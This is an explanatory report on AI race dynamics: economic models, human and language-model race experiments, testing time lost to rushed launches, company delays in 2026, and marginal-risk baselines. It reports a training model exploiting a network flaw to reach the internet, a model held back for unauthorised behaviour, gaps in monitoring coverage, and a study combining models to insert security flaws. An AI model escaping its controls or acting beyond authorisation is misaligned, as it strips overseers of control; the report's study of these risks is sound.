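The models disagree about whether waiting makes anyone safer. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate regardless, so a player that waits faces the same risk and wins none of the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously, and a leader that pauses lowers the hazard. The AI market of late 2026 looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model in one respect, since several companies earn large revenues from models released within days of one another and none has been shut out. People who expect a sudden jump to systems that confer a decisive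 advantage will find Tan's assumptions more natural. The results show that a race model's conclusion depends heavily on what the second-placed firm receives.

### How much of the race is about winning

A company may race because it is impatient for the benefits of better AI, cares too little about harm to others, or wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these reasons. In it, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A lab that devotes a smaller share takes longer to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

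Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept the delay. If one rule sets the pace for all three labs, the answer is 0.25% a month, which is the loss from getting the benefits a month later. A lab deciding for itself bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, which raises the figure to 0.75%. Arriving early also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, which adds another 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore refuses a month's delay unless it cuts the hazard by about 8.3%, 33 times what the common rule would require.

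| | Share of computing power for capability research | Time to reach the final AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all of the hazard it adds, removing the prize closes only 39%. The two motives multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to split the gap between them. The prize's share, averaged over the two orders, is 65%.

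These numbers depend heavily on what Gan put into the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, and Gan says they are not estimates. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the competition for the prize to whatever value produces that result. In the model, the prize therefore accounts for all the speed that the other two motives cannot explain. If real labs race partly because they are overconfident or copy one another, the model would attribute that to a desire to win.

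If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If that risk is below about 12%, the labs don't behave as assumed, however strong the competition. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, but those answers don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the model's figure.

Gan also finds that if one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The rivals slow down because the careful lab is no longer much of a threat, so they have less to win by hurrying. If the lab makes only a small cut, whether its rivals slow down or speed up depends on how large the prize is compared with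 what every surviving lab keeps, and at Gan's chosen values their pace doesn't change.

Racing labs partly offset extra safety work by doing more capability research, much as in the model of rival states. If every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, all they have left. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%, but one rule for all three labs would bring it to 4% with the same safety effort.

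One of Gan's results conflicts with the previous section's worry about open weights. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan admits that real publication falls well short of this. Companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever comes out. Publishing a trained model's weights is also different from publishing how to make the next one.

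### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment grew out of models in which a race lasts for many rounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two development teams choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions or ignore them. They share the market in proportion to their speed, and the chance of a disaster grows with the number of times the winner skipped precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier analysis of this kind of race, includes a strategy that responds to what the rival does. Adding it did not change the conditions under which safe development wins out, so matching a rival made little difference in the model.

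Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe opponent, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe opponent, 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

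Unsafe play carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The expected earnings for a nine-round race, the average length, show which choices the rules reward if each player sticks to one throughout.

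| Own choice | Opponent's choice | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a 10% cap, Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does. With the higher caps, the best choice is to match the opponent. But players can also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize against an opponent who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, that one move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, so it isn't surprising that people often played Unsafe even in the riskiest group.

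Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the cap was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices. But unsafe play was almost identical in the two groups, and appetite for risk did not predict people's choices. They added the 10% group later, because their model implied that differences would appear at lower risk.

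In a further analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round on, the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. The odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe as after Safe (a logit coefficient of about 0.6). A player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent played Unsafe.

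The evidence for the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is weaker. Among players who had just played Safe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. But this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, and then only just (p = 0.048). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

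These patterns are exploratory and might not appear in another experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their figures don't isolate the effect of one move on the next, because each player's choices depend on the whole history of the race. For example, two players who have provoked each other since the first round will appear to match each other's latest moves.

Even if the matching is real, people's views of what is acceptable may not have changed. The table shows that at the two higher caps a sensible player would often match the opponent just to earn more. The coefficient also can't show whether people respond more strongly to Unsafe moves than to Safe ones, as a ratchet requires. It compares choices after the two kinds of move, so the same gap would appear whether the Unsafe move frightened people or the Safe move reassured them.

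### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to language models. They compared seven commercial models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Players | Share of Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
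| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, but its pattern of play was different. People behaved in many different ways, while most of the models each kept to a narrow range. When the researchers grouped players by their moves and positions, the human players appeared in all eleven groups. Every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into just two, both of which began with the two players choosing Safe.

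The models also reacted to different things. In a statistical model of Unsafe choices, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for the human players and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on how far ahead or behind it was, and those of two of the Gemini models on the risk cap. So not every player who understands the rules of this game matches its rival.

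It is doubtful that all the models understood the rules. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. When they showed it a card with the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the game had not changed. They did not report a full test like this for the seven commercial models, so those models' choices may also depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the incentives.

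In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally played Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), as the theory about falling behind predicts. When the prompt described its company's boss as someone who likes risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The researchers call these results exploratory. The results are probably most useful as a warning to anyone who wants to use language models as stand-ins for companies in studies of racing.

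### Why a race model is rarely a ratchet

Most of these models give the players fixed goals and derive their behaviour from those goals. If the incentives return to what they were, so does the behaviour, because the players have no habits or precedents and no staff who have only ever worked under the changed conditions. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses once. In Gan's, each lab picks a single research share and keeps it for the whole race. Such a model can explain why companies would all test less while competition is intense, but it cannot show that they would continue to test less after competition eased.

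Fudenberg and Koh's middle region is a partial exception. Take the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, and suppose both firms are pacing. They then come to believe that the hazard is only 0.4, perhaps because several powerful models have come out without incident. At 0.4 only racing can last, so they race. If they later return to their original estimate of 0.9, pacing is possible again, but so is racing, and a firm that slows alone still loses money. Racing would become unsustainable only if the hazard rose above 1.

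Fudenberg and Koh don't model how firms move from one pattern to the other, so this extends their argument. Both firms would gain by agreeing to switch back, so they could escape the trap if they can talk to each other and trust what they hear. But their time to do so is limited, because capabilities don't go away. With these numbers, once both firms have raced for about an eighth of a unit of time past the threshold, they are so far above it that each does better by continuing to race than by pausing until safety catches up. After that, even an agreement to pause would not be in their interest, although their view of how much danger is acceptable hasn't changed.

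The threat that keeps both firms pacing can also cause lasting damage. In one version of the model, both firms pace until either departs from the plan, then race forever. This deters departures well when the firms can see each other's actions clearly. Real companies see mostly launch dates, so they could set off a permanent race by misreading one early launch.

Neither of these is the kind of ratchet in which a company comes to see seven weeks of testing as normal, and the experiment gives only a little evidence about that kind. Once Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for the opponent's last move and the state of the race, a player's own last choice did not reliably predict the next one, so there was no clear sign of habit. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round did tend to choose it later, but that could be because some people are more aggressive from the start. Nine rounds against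 a stranger on the internet is also a very short time to form a norm.

A more direct test would pair people with a scripted opponent that plays Safe, switches to Unsafe for a few rounds and then returns to Safe for good. If participants also returned to Safe, and did so as quickly as they had left it, they would only have been responding to incentives. If many of them kept playing Unsafe after the opponent had returned to Safe, that would be much better evidence of a ratchet than anything in the current race experiments.

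## Release timing and the time left for testing

In the race experiments, players chose openly between a safe move and an unsafe one. Real developers rarely face such a clear choice. When a rival launches first, a developer's own launch date moves earlier but its list of safety work stays the same length. The time for testing can then shrink without anyone at the company deciding that testing matters less.

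### Why testing gives way first

A frontier model takes months to train, and much of the safety work has to wait until training is nearly over. Evaluators do capability elicitation, trying to get the strongest performance they can out of the model, for instance by giving it tools or extra training on a task, because a dangerous ability may not appear in response to a simple question. Outside testers need a version close to the one customers will use. Engineers adjust the safeguards to address the dangers the tests reveal, and should then test again. The system card comes last because it describes all of this.

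Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company plans to spend 40 weeks on a new model. A rival launches in week 25, and executives bring their own launch forward by three weeks. Training also overruns by a week, as may often happen.

| Stage | Original plan (weeks) | After the rival's launch (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 | 31 |
| Elicitation and internal tests | 3 | 2 |
| Outside testing | 3 | 1 |
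| Safeguard tuning and retesting | 3 | 2 |
| Final review and system card | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 37 |

The whole project is 7.5% shorter, but the work after training has lost 40% of its time. Only the later weeks could still be shortened, because by week 25 the company had already paid for most of the training, and cutting it short would have produced a weaker model, which defeats the purpose of hurrying.

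A company can make up for some of the lost testing time by testing checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, but later training may add abilities the checkpoints lacked. It can also launch to a few customers and keep testing while access is still easy to withdraw, which is probably the better compromise.

A short window also limits what a company can do about the problems it finds. In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that, without the right safeguards, people could use the company's next model to help create bioweapons. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was days from release, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. A company with eight weeks left can respond to such a warning by building and testing a new safeguard, but one with a few days left has to either delay the release or go ahead with whatever safeguards it can put together.

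When progress is faster, a developer loses more of it by waiting for tests, even if no rival changes its plans. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a developer loses as much progress in a ten-week wait as it would have lost in a twenty-week wait a year before. METR's researchers thought much of the speed-up came from AI itself, and AI may also make testing faster.

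### Launches that rivals hurried

To show that the timing channel affected a particular launch, an outsider needs evidence that the company moved the date because of a rival and tested less as a result. Reporters have rarely found both.

| Launch | Did a rival move the date? | Did the company test less? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes, according to insiders | Unclear |
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | Yes, according to staff | Staff describe looser reviews; Google points to added guardrails |
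| An OpenAI model, spring 2025 | Unclear | Yes, according to press reports |
| OpenAI's next model after Gemini 3, December 2025 | Possibly | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

ChatGPT was a hurried launch. In 2022 OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 early the next year, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Its executives changed their minds, partly to get feedback from users and partly because some of them feared that rivals would release chatbots first, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times. OpenAI updated an unreleased chatbot built on an improved GPT-3 and launched it as ChatGPT thirteen days later. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, roughly as planned. Fear of rivals therefore hurried a product based on an older model, but seems not to have changed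 GPT-4's release date.

At least one rival could have done what those executives feared. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, about three months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose not to release it. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that an early release might have pushed other companies to launch without proper safety checks, NDTV reported. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars, and a race began anyway. OpenAI didn't know Anthropic was holding back, so it could hardly have done the same in response. Amodei told the magazine he suspected he had made the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

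ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days. Meta had released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months earlier, but it drew little public interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed this on the company having made it safe. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Meta employee described internal memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always looked for efficient reviews but gave priority to making the right decisions.

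Google's response to OpenAI's launch is the best-documented case. The company declared a "code red" in December 2022 and set up a fast-track review called the Green Lane. *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, a forum post that quotes the New York Times, describes an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly criticised the plan, saying that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

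Google scored products for readiness in several categories, which provides rare figures for something close to an accepted safety margin. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that products would still need 100% on child safety. For fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough instead of 99%. The following March, she overruled members of her team whose risk evaluation had concluded that Bard, Google's chatbot, was not ready. Google released it soon afterwards as an "experiment". Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) carries the Bloomberg investigation that reported these details, based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

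Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees thought Google had tested enough and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

The investigation connects a rival's launch to a lower threshold more directly than any other public account. But the lower threshold concerned biased answers, and Gennai kept the strictest threshold for child safety, so the investigation doesn't show that Google would have relaxed a test for catastrophic harm. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out, doubted that Google had been slow out of care. She told the Washington Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.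 If she was right, Google mostly gave up caution about bad publicity, and its margin against serious harm may have changed less than the scores suggest.

OpenAI declared its own code red three years later, just after Google released Gemini 3, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Altman's memo prioritized improvements to ChatGPT over other projects, such as personal assistants. It also announced that a new model, which had outperformed Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, would be released the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT*. The memo is good evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence that it changed the launch date, because a model a week from release has normally finished training and the launch could not have been moved up by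 much.

The three launches of November 2026, all between the 9th and the 17th, could have fallen close together by chance, though they look like the plainest sign of racing. If three companies each launched on a random day in every eight-week period, all three dates would fall within nine days of one another in about 6% of periods, or once every two and a half years. Several clusters in one year would be hard to attribute to chance. Even then, outsiders could not tell from the dates whether a company had lost testing time. One company might have had a finished model waiting and released it when a rival moved, losing no testing time, while another might have lost several weeks by hurrying to match a rival.

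### Faster tests or weaker tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check a major new model, less time than for earlier releases, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

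OpenAI gave a fuller defence that month in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said advances in reasoning had let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated evaluations that could keep up. Experts would still do "deep dives" to make sure the automated tests measured the right things. The update also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

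Some of this defence is persuasive. A program can ask a model thousands of test questions overnight, and a small update to a model that experts have already studied should need less work than a new model. OpenAI also attributes its faster pace to better technology, and if that is the main cause, testing might have become shorter even without competition.

An automated test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. OpenAI ran into a similar limit with its monitoring systems, which watch running models for signs of dangerous behaviour. Before the attack on Hugging Face, it had concentrated them on the work it considered most dangerous, and they did not cover every training run that used tools. It then extended them to all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and evaluations with tools for its more capable models.

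Small updates also add up, as the accepted damage did in NASA's O-ring reviews. After twelve updates, a model may be far more capable than the last version that experts examined closely.

A company could check whether its faster tests are weaker by having experts spend several more weeks on every model that passes the automated evaluations and counting the serious problems they find. If they found none in model after model, the shorter tests would probably be good enough. OpenAI's deep dives sound like a version of this comparison. Publishing the results would answer the critics better than claiming that automation is efficient.

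### Launches that companies delayed

OpenAI slowed down several times in the second half of 2026, so competitors' releases were not the only influence on its schedule. The year's first outside pressure on that schedule came in June, when the US government asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

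On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which it describes as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would expand its testing and slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

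OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and described the wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and so was much of the work on Astra, until engineers could move it to more secure systems. Monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

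OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic, its closest rival, was publicly refusing to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay had an obvious cost. But OpenAI had just had a serious incident, and a company in that position may fear another one more than losing a few weeks.

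On 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Soon afterwards it held back a nearly finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 28 September 2026).

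Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) mentions the release as evidence that OpenAI, which had given up one version, had not stopped launches in general. The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new requirements slow the pace of releases.

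Anthropic's six-week delay affected a model whose training had not yet begun. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the work is not satisfactory by January. Anthropic kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in the months before, and Lotz lists paused launches among the safety practices the company had already adopted, so the pauses in the headline probably applied to particular models. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds were buying them.

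Most of what is known about hurried launches comes from dissatisfied staff, often speaking anonymously, who have reason to exaggerate the rush. Companies announced most of the delays themselves and have reason to exaggerate their caution, especially in 2026, when they were under heavy public pressure to look careful. Outsiders rarely know the original schedule, so they usually cannot tell whether a launch was hurried or had always been planned for that date.

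### A missing test delays nothing

In most of these delays, the company had found a problem that people arguing for delay could point to. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its test results, stopped training after a model got past its network controls, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved.

A company that gives its testers less time will find fewer problems, and so have fewer reasons to delay a release. If a rival's launch leads it to cut two weeks of outside testing, the executives who approve the release never hear about the problems those weeks would have revealed. A company can therefore sincerely promise to hold back any model that fails its tests, while competition reduces the number of tests a model could fail. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad result can outweigh a rival's schedule, but outsiders can learn little from it about launches in which nobody had time to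 get such a result.

A fixed waiting period avoids this problem because nobody has to find anything to justify it. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on improving later models. The rule doesn't cover public launches, and a company that sets its own waiting period can also shorten it. But when a deadline moves, staff can defend 14 days more easily than "enough testing", which can be reinterpreted to mean less.

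Launch dates may also become less useful for judging how carefully companies test. In November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some of their unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic warned that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports. A company that uses a model only for its own research still competes with rivals, so the start of the next training run may replace the launch date as the deadline that limits testing time.

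## Marginal risk measured against rivals' models

A company may shorten its tests to meet a deadline without changing its written standards, but rivals' releases also give it an argument for lowering those standards. If an equally capable model is already available without safeguards, anyone the company refuses can use that model instead, so the company's safeguards prevent little harm.

The argument depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. Companies have a good reason to work with marginal risk instead of absolute, or total, risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has enough evidence to estimate the total, but a company can measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with its model than without it. Choosing the baseline is harder. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen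 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models.

### Why a careful company might lower its safeguards

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to get an AI model's help with a cyberattack they could not carry out alone. A company's classifier blocks 95 of them. If no other model could help, the classifier prevents 95 attacks. Then a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no safeguards. The 95 people it blocked switch to the rival's model, and 100 attacks go ahead whether or not the company keeps its classifier.

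Even so, the classifier blocks some legitimate requests, uses computing power and delays launches while engineers test it. Customers tired of refusals may also move to the unprotected model. A company that cared only about preventing harm might therefore drop the classifier and spend the money saved on helping defenders fix their software.

A company under commercial pressure can make this argument sincerely, because it doesn't involve profit. Anthropic and OpenAI both defended provisions in their frameworks by arguing that stricter safeguards would do little good in such a case. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, but they also point out that safeguards are expensive and that measuring risk against competitors' models saves money, a motive none of the frameworks mentions.

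Even in this form, the argument covers only the capabilities that the rival's model shares. If the company's next model can carry out attacks that the rival's cannot, the classifier is useful again. The company has to rebuild a safeguard it has become used to operating without, while hurrying to launch.

### From open weights to rivals' models

Marginal risk became a common idea in AI policy through the debate over open weights. Opponents of open release warned, for example, that published models could provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Supporters replied that the same information was already on the internet. An early policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models or older technologies.

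Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a six-step method. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the existing risk and defences in a world without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the additional risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

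Kapoor and colleagues tried the method themselves and got different results for different threats. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where attackers already had tools and defenders could use the models too. They found that open image models added considerable risk of non-consensual sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt a model to a particular victim. They expected their assessments to change as models and defences improved, and the vulnerability finding, which dates from February 2024, is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

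The 25 authors included researchers at Meta and Hugging Face, companies with an interest in open models, but they acknowledged the method's limits. They warned that it is not a complete way to make release decisions because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of and doesn't get companies to coordinate.

Kapoor and colleagues wanted people who claimed that open models were dangerous to show how much danger those models added. Companies that lower their safeguards because of a rival have since used marginal risk to decide how much protection their own customers and the public will get.

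Open-weight developers also measure themselves against closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI (Zhipu AI), recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier. Models that match the frontier need standardised tests, and those well below it need only lighter measures. If the frontier advances quickly, a model that would have needed an outside audit one year may qualify for the lighter measures the next, though it is no less capable. The framework limits this effect with "red lines", outcomes so dangerous that a developer should suspend a release that crosses them.

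Microsoft considers the open-weight models already available when it judges how much risk its own models add. If closed developers use open models as their baseline and open developers use closed ones, each group can cite the other's releases to justify its own.

Comparing an open model with a closed one on capability tests also leaves out the closed model's protections. Anthropic gives only verified organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.2. If somebody published the weights of a model that scored the same on every test, criminals would gain an ability they had not had before.

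### The choice of baseline

Williams and colleagues list four baselines: human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The result can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose a new model helps 26% of novices complete a dangerous task in a test (this number and the others in the table are invented).

| Baseline | Novices who succeed | Increase with the new model |
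|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 10% | 16 points |
| The company's previous model | 20% | 6 points |
| The best rival model available | 24% | 2 points |

All three increases are accurate. The 16 points are how much AI has raised the danger so far, and the 2 points are how much this release would add today. A company that announces a small increase without naming the baseline tells the public very little about the danger.

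Alaga and Chen addressed this problem in a workshop paper, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which appears to be the same paper under another title, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, each model can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

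Some researchers measure marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies and case studies to estimate the risk in a world where nobody uses language models, then estimates how much the models add. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". It especially criticizes developers who would justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their last one, which it calls a slippery slope.

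*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that if companies count the risk that rivals are expected to create, each might behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

### Three judgements about a rival

Before lowering its safeguards, a company has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how much the change would add to total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious difficulties with all three judgements, and none of the companies explains in its framework how it would make them.

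A company can overestimate a rival's capability if it relies on press releases and published test scores, which may exaggerate it. Rivals sometimes help with the comparison, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they worked together on evaluations in 2025. But a company that is unsure whether its own model has crossed a threshold will rarely be sure about a rival's.

A company can also underestimate a rival's safeguards, many of which it cannot see. Even with full access, it would need a way to tell whether two different sets of safeguards protect equally well, and companies seem to lack rigorous methods for judging their own. Williams and colleagues add that companies may be biased toward overrating their own safeguards and underrating their competitors', especially under commercial pressure.

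A company that wrongly decides a rival is careless may cut its own safeguards, whereas one that wrongly decides a rival is careful leaves them alone.

Looking at several rivals makes this worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five rivals' models are equally risky, and that a company's estimates of their risk have random errors of about 10% (one standard deviation). On average, the model that looks riskiest will seem about 12% riskier than it really is. If the company aims to make its own model 5% safer than that one, its model will end up about 6% riskier than all five. If the rivals follow the same rule, they will then measure their next models against this riskier one.

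### Whether attackers would switch

Even if a developer judges a rival's model accurately, lowering its own safeguards could still increase total risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify conditions under which total risk would stay the same. Attackers would have to know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

In the earlier example, all 95 people whom the classifier blocked switched to the rival's model. Suppose instead that only 60% of them know the rival's model could help, and 80% of those get it working. About 46 then carry out their attacks and 49 give up. With the 5 people who got past the classifier, that makes 51 attacks a year. Removing the classifier would raise the number to 100, so it still prevents about half the attacks even though an unprotected model is freely available.

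Attackers may not know which model is most useful to them, because it may not be the best known. A company that publicly explains why it lowered its safeguards might tell them where to look. It is probably easy to switch between two chatbots but harder to switch from a chatbot to a large open-weight model, which users have to run themselves. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among people with substantial computing power and expertise. They also warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without doing any difficult work.

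Both conditions are likely to become truer over time, as people learn about an unprotected model and build easier ways to use it. A company that keeps its safeguards for a year after a rival's careless release may therefore prevent a lot of harm during that year, even if the safeguards are almost useless by the end.

The third condition is the least likely to hold. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether somebody could do more harm with two models than with either one alone. They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complied but lacked skill. In one experiment, the strong model wrote secure programs and the weak model edited them to add a security flaw. One pair succeeded about 40% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

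The gains varied a lot. Another weak model already succeeded about a quarter of the time by itself, and pairing it with a strong model raised that by only a few percentage points. Combinations mostly did better when either model was stronger. The exact rates are less reliable than this pattern because the researchers used one language model to write the tasks and another to judge the results.

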